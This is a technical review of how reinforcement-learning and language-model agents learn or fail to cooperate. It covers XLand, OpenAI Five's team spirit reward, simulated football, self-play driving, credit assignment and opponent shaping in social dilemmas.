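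Training ran for five generations. At the end of each one, the researchers selected the best agent, and the next generation learned partly by imitating it for the first four billion steps. The selected agent also joined the pool of partners and opponents, which had begun with only a player that did nothing and one that acted at random. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for alternately achieving a goal and undoing it. This encouraged them to move things around, whereas an agent that simply collects points has a reason to leave things as they are once it is earning reward.

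### Measuring progress without a single score

Averaging points across tasks would be misleading because one task may allow 800 points and another only 20. For each game, the system estimated the best score achievable by a mixture of the agents trained so far, then divided each agent's score by that estimate. It recorded every percentile of an agent's normalized scores across games, from the 0th to the 50th. One agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more.

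Suppose agent A scores 30% at the 10th percentile and 70% at the median, while agent B scores 20% and 80%. Neither is better, because each leads at one percentile. The comparison leaves out percentiles above the median, so an agent gets no credit for excelling at a minority of games while failing the rest. In the later generations, the choice of which agents to copy depended only on the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

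### Results on held-out games

The main test used 1,678 combinations of worlds and games absent from training, each with seven different sets of co-players. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the tasks, which is a low bar because one successful step out of 900 is enough. Stooke and colleagues traced the remaining failures to tasks that people couldn't solve either, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. Scores were measured against a fixed set of older agents, so they could exceed 100%. The agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median.

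The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand. One was a one-on-one version of capture the flag with cubes as flags. The best fourth-generation agent often got lost on its way home, while the fifth-generation agent usually brought the cube back. The final agent never scored on some of the hand-written tasks. It fell into a chasm it needed to bridge, couldn't build several ramps in a row, and failed to lead a following player onto a particular floor. The abstract's claim that the agent scored on every evaluation level humans could solve holds only for the machine-generated test set.

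Thirty minutes of further training taught the agent to lead its follower. On a selection of hand-written tasks, the original agent scored 39% of the theoretical maximum, and further training on each task raised this to 77%. An agent trained from scratch for the same time scored 9%. XLand training therefore seems to have been a good starting point even for tasks the agent couldn't yet do well.

### Did the XLand agents learn to cooperate?

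The held-out games ranged from fully competitive to fully cooperative. The agent improved on the older agents most in the competitive ones.

To study social behaviour, the researchers saved 13 snapshots of the final agent during training and played every pair against each other. In one game, an agent could use either of two spheres to meet its goal, while the other player needed a particular one. Later snapshots more often took the sphere the other player didn't need, although this didn't earn them more reward on average.

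Another game was a version of chicken, with these intended payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Dominate** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Snapshots of the agents from later in training cooperated more when playing with copies of themselves, but tended to dominate when playing against early snapshots. Stooke and colleagues suggested that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner.

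Self-interest could explain both trends. In this version of chicken, cooperating earns 1 whatever the other player does, and dominating earns more only if the other gives way more than half the time. A weak opponent may often give way because it can't compete, whereas an equally skilled one is riskier to challenge. Mutual cooperation also earns the pair only 2 points in total, compared with 3 when one player dominates and the other gives way. The result shows that agents adjusted to their partners, but it is weak evidence that they learned to give up reward for their partners' benefit.

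### AdA and rules that agents must discover

DeepMind's next system also varied the rules of the world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), which was trained in an extended XLand where objects can react. A yellow sphere that comes near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier ones, but its network doesn't change during the test.

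AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of held-out single-player tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of lag.

DeepMind trained a separate agent on a mixture of single-player tasks and cooperative tasks in which two players had the same goal. The agent improved with repeated attempts on almost 90% of the held-out cooperative tasks. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent did much better than one copy paired with a player that acted at random, which the researchers interpreted as division of labour. But a random player may also get in the way, for example by triggering a reaction at the wrong moment, so a partner that stood still would have been a better comparison.

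Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the richness of its tasks and the size of its network were limited. They expect that ten times more computing power would almost certainly not have kept the same system open-ended.

### Choosing the world and the opponent together

XLand's filter selected tasks of suitable difficulty. A related approach selects tasks by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earned and what the best possible play would have earned. The best possible play is usually unknown, so regret must be estimated. High regret indicates that the agent has something to learn. An impossible task has no regret because even the best possible play would earn no more than the agent did.

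With two players, regret depends on both the world and the opponent. Suppose an agent in a game of laser tag has the following regrets:

| | Open field | Maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sniper** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| **Ambusher** | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| **Average** | 0.30 | 0.70 | |

Choosing the opponent and the world separately, each by its higher average regret, gives a sniper in a maze, where the regret is only 0.5. The agent has most to learn from the ambusher in the maze, but the ambusher's average is low because it is harmless in the open.

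MAESTRO, which Samvelyan (2024) presents in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, avoids this mistake by choosing opponents and environments as pairs. It keeps a population of past opponents and stores a separate set of high-regret environments for each. Samvelyan compared regrets across 16 random environments in laser tag and in car racing, contrasting the pair that had the highest regret with the opponent and the environment that each had the highest average regret on their own.

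MAESTRO applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The reason for choosing the world and the other player together should also apply to cooperative games, because a partner may be easy to work with in one world and difficult in another. But selecting for high regret could favour partners that are hard to work with, and results from competitive games don't show whether practising with them would help.

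### Social dilemmas with changing rules

XLand and AdA tested cooperation mainly where players shared a goal. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two harder games in *OpenSocialJax*, both social dilemmas for five players. In OpenCleanup, players earn reward by eating apples, but apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. In OpenHarvest, apples regrow faster when more are left nearby, so a group that eats too quickly destroys its orchard.

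Both games have random maps and hidden rules. To clean the river, for example, players must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are about 58 million possible rule sets. The map and rules stay fixed for five trials of up to 400 steps, then change. Players cannot talk, but they keep notes from one trial to the next.

The researchers tested eight models in teams of five copies. To track who did the cleaning, they calculated an effective number of cleaners:

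$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is player $i$'s share of the cleaning. Five equal shares give 5. If one player does 60% and the others 10% each, the result is 2.5. This number fell over the trials for nearly every model. A fall can reflect useful specialisation, and teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept both their total cleaning and their rewards high. Teams of GPT-6 Sol and several other models cleaned less and earned less, which looks more like free-riding.

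In OpenHarvest, every team emptied its orchard before the end of each trial. Claude Opus 5.5's orchard lasted longest, but it ran out sooner after the second trial. By then nearly all of the model's agents had concluded in their notes that restraint wasn't worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

When five different models played together, Claude kept cleaning the river while others almost stopped. The team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In the mixed OpenHarvest team, Claude stopped letting apples regrow, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it did for weaker teams.

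Learning the rules of a new environment therefore didn't reliably lead agents to cooperate, and they sometimes learned from experience to stop cooperating. However, Guo and colleagues tested only three of the millions of configurations for each game and trained none of the models. They leave open whether training across many such dilemmas would help.

### Games written by language models

XLand can generate a huge number of games, but only from its fixed set of objects and relations. A language model can instead write the code for a new game. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a complete JavaScript game from a short description. A program then checked that the game ran and that repeating the same actions produced the same images.

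The researchers produced versions of 24 existing games and trained agents on them at an average of more than a million steps per second, using one machine with four graphics processors. They also changed the rules and maps with simple instructions. One variant of *Breakout* has three balls in play, and a variant of *Flappy Bird* requires the player to fall through a hoop.

This makes it much easier to vary games in ways that nobody planned. But the automatic check doesn't determine whether a game is worth learning, and a person still chose what to request. An open-ended regime would also need a way to choose the next game based on what the agents had already learned. *Breakout* and *Flappy Bird* are single-player games, so success with them doesn't show that generated games would teach teamwork.

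### Does variety help, or just more computing?

Large open-ended systems also use large networks and long training runs, so their overall success doesn't show what variety contributes. Stooke and colleagues tested versions of the XLand method with parts removed, training every agent for 20 billion steps. Removing the task filter cut performance at the 10th percentile by about 65%. The AdA researchers found that both of their methods for selecting tasks beat random selection from the same pool, even with the same amount of computation. These results are good evidence that choosing suitable tasks helps, but they don't isolate the effect of variety, because the range of available tasks was the same in each comparison.

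The AdA researchers tested variety more directly by training networks of the same size on two pools of tasks. One pool had 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, or 200 million combinations, and the other had 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, or 25 billion combinations. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, and the gap was wider when the network was larger. The researchers say they kept the training configuration consistent within each comparison, so extra computing probably doesn't explain the difference.

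That experiment increased the number of worlds and games together, so it can't separate their effects. It also used single-player tasks and one training run per condition. The XLand snapshots are the closest evidence on cooperation, but the agents in later snapshots had trained longer and on different tasks. Separating these causes would require training agents for the same time with different ranges of partners, worlds or goals, then testing them in games where helping another player lowers an agent's own reward.

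## How much does teamwork depend on sharing the reward?

Agents can learn to work together without a shared reward if their interests already overlap enough. Simulated drivers have learned to merge even though each was rewarded only for its own driving, because a collision is bad for everyone. Where teammates compete for the same resources, sharing the reward removes their reason to compete. But it also makes it harder for each agent to learn which of its actions helped, and some agents may learn to do nothing. To address this in the video game Dota 2, OpenAI started with mostly individual rewards and shared them more as training went on.

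### The team spirit formula

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience, so teammates can compete for both.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one neural network each control a hero. Some rewards, such as those for gold and experience, went only to the hero that earned them. Others, including 5 points for winning, went to all five heroes. A setting called team spirit, $\tau$, then determined how much each hero shared. If $\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s reward before sharing and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average, the hero receives

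$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one of the five heroes earns 10 points and the others earn nothing, so the average is 2. With a team spirit of 0, that hero keeps all 10. With a team spirit of 0.5, it gets $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$, and each teammate gets 1. With a team spirit of 1, all five get 2.

The formula also determines when helping a teammate pays. If a hero gives up $c$ points, it loses $(1-0.8\tau)c$ after sharing. If this earns a teammate $b$ points, the hero gets back $0.2\tau b$. Helping therefore raises the hero's own reward only if

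$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{5-4\tau}{\tau}$$

The table shows how this threshold falls as team spirit rises. The last column shows how much of the variation in a hero's reward comes from its teammates, which is the drawback of sharing. This assumes that the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount before sharing.

| Team spirit | Reward for the hero that earns 10 | Reward for each teammate | Points a teammate must gain per point given up | Variance due to teammates |
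|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Helping never pays | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 | More than 12.7 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | More than 6 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | More than 2.25 | 44% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | More than 1 | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. In a team of five facing that choice, cooperating would increase a player's reward only if team spirit were above 0.83.

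Even with a team spirit of 0, the heroes would not have been completely selfish, because they all received the points for winning. But at the start of a match, 1,000 gold was worth 6 points to the hero that collected it, more than the win was.

### Why OpenAI raised team spirit during training

Berner and colleagues started with a team spirit of 0.3 and later raised it to 1. When rewards are shared early in training, a hero that attacks clumsily might still be rewarded because a teammate elsewhere on the map did something useful. Less sharing gave each hero clearer feedback while it learned to fight and collect resources. Once heroes have these skills, individual rewards become more of a problem, because a hero can gain by taking gold that a teammate would use better.

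As the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. This makes sense if all five heroes share the reward for gold, but the researchers didn't test whether the higher team spirit caused the change.

Berner and colleagues did compare several fixed values of team spirit in smaller runs of about a week. A value of 0 gave the fastest progress at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The agents in these runs became better than a simple scripted bot but remained far below professional level. The researchers expected a value of 1 to work best later in training, but these runs were too short to test that.

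A second full-scale run, called Rerun, raised team spirit from 0.3 to only 0.8, starting after 13 days. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so complete sharing isn't necessary to play at that level. Rerun also had the final version of the game and training software from the start, so its wins don't show that 0.8 is better than 1.

In another small Dota run, the only reward was for winning or losing, which teammates always share. The agents learned more slowly than with the full set of rewards, but still learned to beat the scripted bot consistently. They played the opening less effectively but coordinated fights near the end of the game. In capture the flag, an agent rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. The discount factor, which affects how far ahead an agent looks, probably explains part of the difference. By OpenAI's measure, the Dota agents in this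 run looked about an hour ahead, while DeepMind's discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of less than seven seconds.

### Results against and alongside people

OpenAI Five lost both of its matches at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. By then it had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. OpenAI (2019) credited the improvement to eight times more training computation, not to a change in rewards.

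The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Over four days of public play, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This includes 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Without them, the win rate is still 99.0%.

The five Dota agents were helped to work together by their shared reward, but also by having almost the same information about the match and by networks that pooled some of what each hero observed. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents had neither of these last two advantages. The Dota results therefore show what a closely connected team can do with a shared reward, but they don't isolate the effect of sharing it.

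OpenAI also tried teams of two people and three agents, although the agents had trained only with copies of themselves. It described their ability to play with people as "rudimentary" and was surprised that the mixed teams worked as well as they did. Testers reported feeling supported by the agents. One tester, the Dota commentator Sheever, said of an agent-controlled hero, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". According to win.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode during the public trial, compared with 15,019 who played against the agents.

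If Viper's death was a deliberate sacrifice, it was consistent with the agents' training. The reward system deducted 1 point when a hero died. With full sharing, each teammate lost 0.2 points whichever hero died, so dying to save another hero brought no extra penalty and helped the team if the survivor was more useful. With a team spirit of 0, the hero that died would have lost the full point.

### When passing appeared in simulated football

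Liu and colleagues rewarded agents in a two-against-two football game for scoring, running towards the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal, and penalised them for conceding. They did not directly reward passing or keeping a useful distance from a teammate. Population-based training adjusted the balance between these rewards according to which agents won.

The researchers counted a pass whenever two teammates kicked the ball one after the other. The number of passes stayed about the same throughout training, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common. At first, both teammates chased the ball, so they spent less time at least five metres apart. Later they spread out again.

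A long pass can reach a teammate by accident. To check whether players took their teammate into account, Liu and colleagues replaced the teammate's position in a player's observations with other possible positions and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed. The effect grew from about 5 billion training steps onwards and was larger than the effect of changing either opponent's position.

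They also set up a situation where passing was clearly a good idea. A player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and a teammate waited on one side. The table gives totals for the first five seconds of 100 trials.

| Training steps | Teammate's side | Successful passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
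| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

The less trained player tried to dribble regardless of where its teammate stood, while the more trained one chose its direction to suit the teammate. This is better evidence of coordination than anything DeepMind reported for capture the flag. But it doesn't show sacrifice, because the agents were rewarded for moving the ball towards the goal, and a forward pass also does that.

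*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) moved the game to human-shaped bodies with 56 controllable joints. The players first imitated recordings of human movement, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two-against-two matches in which a goal rewarded both players on the scoring team. Players acted individually at first and only later learned to pass, move into space and take up defensive positions. One drill had already taught them to kick the ball to a distant target, so the designers specified much of the skill a pass requires, but the players still had to learn when passing was useful.

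Neither study varied how much of the reward teammates shared, so we can't tell from them how much the passing depended on sharing. The same is true of more recent work on robot football. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer* (Taourirte and Mia, 2025) reports 92.3% passing accuracy in simulated four-against-four matches, using a method that simplifies learning by having each robot respond to the average behaviour of the others. *B-Human '26* (2026) covers robot team play with up to 11 players a side. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a company announcement, describes a humanoid robot that learned football in simulation with scoring as its only objective, but leaves larger teams for later work.

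### How drivers learned to merge without a shared reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when no agents share a reward. The Apple researchers built a traffic simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. One neural network controlled all of them, but each had its own destination and reward.

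A driver earned reward for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and staying properly in its lane. It lost reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating or braking too sharply. The simulator gave every driver different random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously and others tended to run lights. Each driver knew its own weights but not the other drivers', so it had to cope with many driving styles. OpenAI had briefly tried randomising team spirit in a similar way, but decided it wasn't helping.

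Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. To see when the drivers learned to merge, the researchers blocked all but one lane of a simulated highway. After 100 million steps of experience, the drivers left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 5 billion, they could merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually failed. By 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, all the drivers got through reliably.

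Self-interest can explain why drivers give way. Suppose a driver loses 1 point for the delay when it gives way and 100 points in a collision. Pushing ahead is then worthwhile only if there is less than a 1% chance that the other driver does the same. A driver rewarded only for its own trip will therefore usually give way when the other driver's intention is unclear. The drivers have to learn how to tell who will go first. A harder test of cooperation would be whether a driver lets someone in, losing time and gaining nothing, when it could safely refuse.

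The trained policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, without training on any of them or on human driving data. In one, nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers judged that none was its fault. In another, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they considered five of those collisions avoidable.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported that their drivers averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in long simulations. For these tests they set every driver's reward weights to prioritise safety, and the same network still controlled all the traffic. The figure therefore shows how well the drivers work with careful copies of themselves, but is weak evidence of how they would perform in mixed traffic.

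Mixed traffic could be harder, because a driver trained among copies of itself that give way gets little practice with drivers that don't. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with different software. The resulting drivers performed worse than Gigaflow's and drove differently from people in some respects.

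Adding human driving data to self-play can reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests with rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 16.8%. Training on 10,000 maps without human data reduced it to 3.2%, so the narrow range of roads in the 100 maps also contributed to the collisions.

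### How sharing can produce idle teammates

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) directly compares individual and shared rewards. Simulated drones learned faster and performed better with individual rewards, and the advantage was clearest when there were more drones. It was smaller when tasks were plentiful and rewards were easy to obtain. This fits the variance calculation for Dota, where four teammates account for 80% of the variation in a fully shared reward. With 20 agents, teammates would account for 95%. But the drones' individual rewards were well aligned with the overall mission, so the comparison mostly shows the drawbacks of sharing rewards and not the benefits.

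Sharing a reward can also teach an agent to stay out of the way. Suppose a football player scores in 60% of its attacks, but only 50% when a less skilled teammate joins in. Both receive the same reward, so the weaker player learns to stand aside and misses the practice it needs to become useful. Liu and colleagues gave this as a reason to be careful with team rewards. DeepMind's freeloading capture-the-flag agent, which sat in a corner while its partner played, may have had the same problem.

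One remedy builds on the comparison mentioned earlier, between the team's total reward, $G$, and what it would have earned without agent $i$, $G_{-i}$. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists "difference rewards", which pay each agent this difference, among the existing approaches to credit assignment:

$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

If a team earns 50 points and would have earned 40 without a particular agent, that agent gets 10. An idle agent gets nothing, however well its teammates do. An agent's actions don't affect $G_{-i}$, the score the team would have earned without it, so it can increase its own reward only by increasing the team's, which in principle removes the motive to defect.

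$G_{-i}$ is hard to find. In a Dota match, one would have to work out how 45 minutes of play would have gone with four heroes instead of five, and the team's score alone doesn't contain this information. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) notes that a designer can always add individual rewards to get a team reward, but can't recover the individual rewards from the total.

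Difference rewards can also assign agents more total credit than the team earned. If two robots are both needed to lift an apple worth 2 points, removing either one would leave the team with nothing, so each receives the full 2. The Shapley value instead averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble, which gives each robot 1 point here. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies this method to teams of language-model agents.

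A language model can also estimate who deserves credit. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) used GPT-4o to rank situations in a simulated rescue task, then used the rankings to train individual rewards. The resulting system penalised an agent that did nothing useful while its teammate made significant progress. This discourages idleness, but it could also undermine teamwork by discouraging useful waiting, as when the robot stands beside a heavy apple until its partner arrives.

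## When do self-interested agents learn to cooperate?

Agents that each learn from their own reward usually end up defecting in a social dilemma, even when they meet repeatedly. Researchers can get them to cooperate by changing the reward, letting an agent account for how its partner learns, or training it with more varied partners. In 2026, ordinary learning produced cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when half of each agent's games were against random strategies. However, most evidence comes from two-player games, and cooperation fell sharply in an experiment with larger groups.

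### Why independent learners defect

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$, player 1's expected payoff is

$$V_1 = 2 + 2q - p, \qquad \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = -1$$

The gradient is −1 whatever player 2 does, so learning always lowers $p$. Player 2's cooperation is worth 2 points to player 1, but this benefit depends only on $q$, which player 1 cannot adjust. The same is true for player 2, so both probabilities fall to zero.

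Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile if the partner reciprocates. Early in training, though, a partner's next move hardly depends on what the agent just did, so an agent that cooperates loses a point and gets almost nothing back. Both agents therefore tend to learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on the repeated game, using the same payoffs with 4 subtracted from each. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 a round, and mutual defection gave each −2. Over 50 runs, the learners averaged −1.98 a round.

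### Gathering and Wolfpack

Outside such tables, an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea of a social dilemma to games that last many steps. They label whole policies as cooperative or defecting, play them against one another, and put the average returns in a two-by-two table. With the standard names for the payoffs (reward $R$, punishment $P$, sucker $S$ and temptation $T$), the game is a sequential social dilemma if

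$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

The condition $T > R$ represents greed, and $P > S$ represents fear of being exploited. Fear alone satisfies the definition, so the stag hunt also counts.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or a hit removed a rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. This isn't strong evidence of cooperation, because an agent that can't collect apples as fast as they grow back has no reason to remove its rival.

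In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture rewards both if both are nearby. The wolves hunted together more when joint captures earned a larger bonus or the capture zone was wider. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

The tables of returns showed that both Gathering and Wolfpack could be prisoner's dilemmas, yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to the harder skill in each game benefiting from a larger network. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

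More patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more in both games. In Gathering, the benefit of removing a rival comes later, so patient agents have more reason to attack. Patience therefore helps cooperation only if an agent's partner will later reward it for cooperating.

### Cleanup, Harvest and group size

Cleanup and Harvest are five-player games, and the language-model versions described earlier were based on them. Players provide a public good in Cleanup by cleaning the river, and protect a shared resource in Harvest by showing restraint. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that both games are social dilemmas by forcing some players to cooperate or defect and comparing what cooperators and defectors earned. Ordinary independent learners failed to find good outcomes for the group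 in either game.

A simple calculation shows why group size should matter. Suppose an agent gives up $c$ apples to clean, its work makes $b$ apples grow, and the $N$ players share them equally. The cleaner gets back $b/N$, so cleaning pays only if

$$\frac{b}{c} > N$$

A self-interested player gains from giving up an apple only if doing so produces more than two apples in a two-player game, or more than five in a five-player game. In Harvest, adding players also raises the risk that someone picks the last apple in an area, after which none grow back there. But Leibo and colleagues always used two players and Hughes and colleagues always used five, so neither experiment measured the effect of group size.

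### Disliking unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a dislike of inequality, borrowing a formula from behavioural economics. Agent $i$ receives

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

where $r_i$ is its reward from the game and $e_i$ is a running total of its recent rewards, in which older ones count for less. The weight $\alpha$ penalises an agent for falling behind others, which the researchers compare to envy. The weight $\beta$ penalises it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. Their strongest results came from $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If a free-rider's recent total is 10 and the other four players each have 2, guilt costs the free-rider 0.4 points, while envy costs each of the others 10.

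In Cleanup, guilt led the group to earn more, clean more and share the rewards more equally, while envy didn't increase cooperation. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly even when all five agents had it, and envy helped much more, even when only one agent had it. Players in both games could fine one another with a beam, and envious agents used it on those who took too much. The penalties from guilt and envy also arrive soon after the selfish act, so an agent doesn't have to connect overpicking with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later.

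The designers chose these preferences, however, so the agents were no longer maximising their own apples. The formula also requires every agent to see what the others earn. Because it penalises only inequality, both penalties are zero if everyone defects and earns nothing.

### Rewarding influence

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for affecting what others do. Agent $k$ gets a bonus for its effect on agent $j$:

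$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[P(a_j \mid a_k, s)\,\|\,P(a_j \mid s)\right]$$

The first distribution describes $j$'s next action given what $k$ actually did, and the second averages over everything $k$ might have done instead. If $j$ ignores $k$, the two are identical and the bonus is zero.

Groups trained with this bonus earned more in Cleanup and Harvest than ordinary learners did. In Cleanup, one agent came to move mainly when it was going after apples, so others could infer from its movement that there were apples they couldn't see. Others respond to an agent's movements only if these carry useful information, which may be why the bonus helped. But blocking someone's path also changes what they do, and the bonus rewards that just as much.

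### Rewarding the success of relatives

Rosseau and colleagues gave each agent an artificial genotype, a short list of genes, and added other agents' payoffs to its reward in proportion to the share of genes they had in common. If $h$ is that share, the gradient for cooperating in a one-shot dilemma changes from $-c$ to

$$hb - c$$

Under Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, an agent should cooperate when $h > c/b$, where $h$ is the fraction of genes it shares with the recipient, $c$ is its cost of cooperating, and $b$ is the recipient's benefit. If the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1, two agents with six genes each must share at least four for cooperation to be worthwhile.

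The researchers trained 64 agents, one for every combination of six two-valued genes. Each could recognise its opponents but didn't know their genotypes. Cooperation appeared at about the level of relatedness the rule predicts, and without the added payoffs all the agents defected. In a second experiment, the agents couldn't tell opponents apart, but the researchers grouped agents with the same genotype into communities on a network. The agents cooperated more when fewer links connected different communities, because most of their partners were then relatives.

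These agents had a discount factor of zero, so reciprocity played no part. The new reward had largely removed the dilemma for close relatives, as team spirit did for teammates in Dota 2. The result shows that simple learners cooperate when the arithmetic predicts they will, but it does not show that they would do so in a game where cooperating takes many steps.

### Steering how the partner learns

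Another approach leaves the reward alone and changes the learning rule. Foerster and colleagues called theirs LOLA, for learning with opponent-learning awareness. It was the first well-known method of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies, a LOLA agent updates its own by

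$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The first term is ordinary learning with step size $\delta$. The extra term multiplies $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$, which measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, by $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, which measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. The number $\eta$ is the size of the learning step agent 1 expects agent 2 to take.

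In the one-shot dilemma the extra term is zero. Player 2's payoff is $2 + 2p - q$, so its gradient is −1 whatever $p$ is, and player 1 has no way to change that. A second round is enough to give it one. Suppose player 2 moves first and cooperates with probability $q$. Player 1 then repays cooperation with probability $\rho$ and never repays defection. Leaving out discounting and constants,

$$V_1 = 2q - \rho q, \qquad V_2 = 2\rho q - q$$

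Ordinary learning changes $\rho$ in proportion to $-q$ because repaying lowers player 1's payoff, so player 1 stops repaying and player 2 then stops cooperating. LOLA adds the term $2\eta(2-\rho)$. When $q$ and $\rho$ are both one half, the ordinary term is −0.5 and the added term is $3\eta$, so player 1 learns to repay more often if $\eta$ is above 1/6. Once $\rho$ exceeds one half, player 2 gains by cooperating.

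In the full repeated game, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation. Most learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Foerster and colleagues also compared the average reward an agent gets from each learning rule:

| | Partner learns ordinarily | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns ordinarily** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
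| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA is better for the agent whichever rule its partner uses, so a self-interested designer choosing between the two would pick it.

LOLA agents could read their partner's parameters, which a real competitor would hide. The researchers tested how much this access mattered in the Coin Game, where a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour.

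LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to steer the other without being steered, and notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable solutions they have reached. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempted repairs, including COLA, which tries to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent.

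### How mutual extortion becomes cooperation

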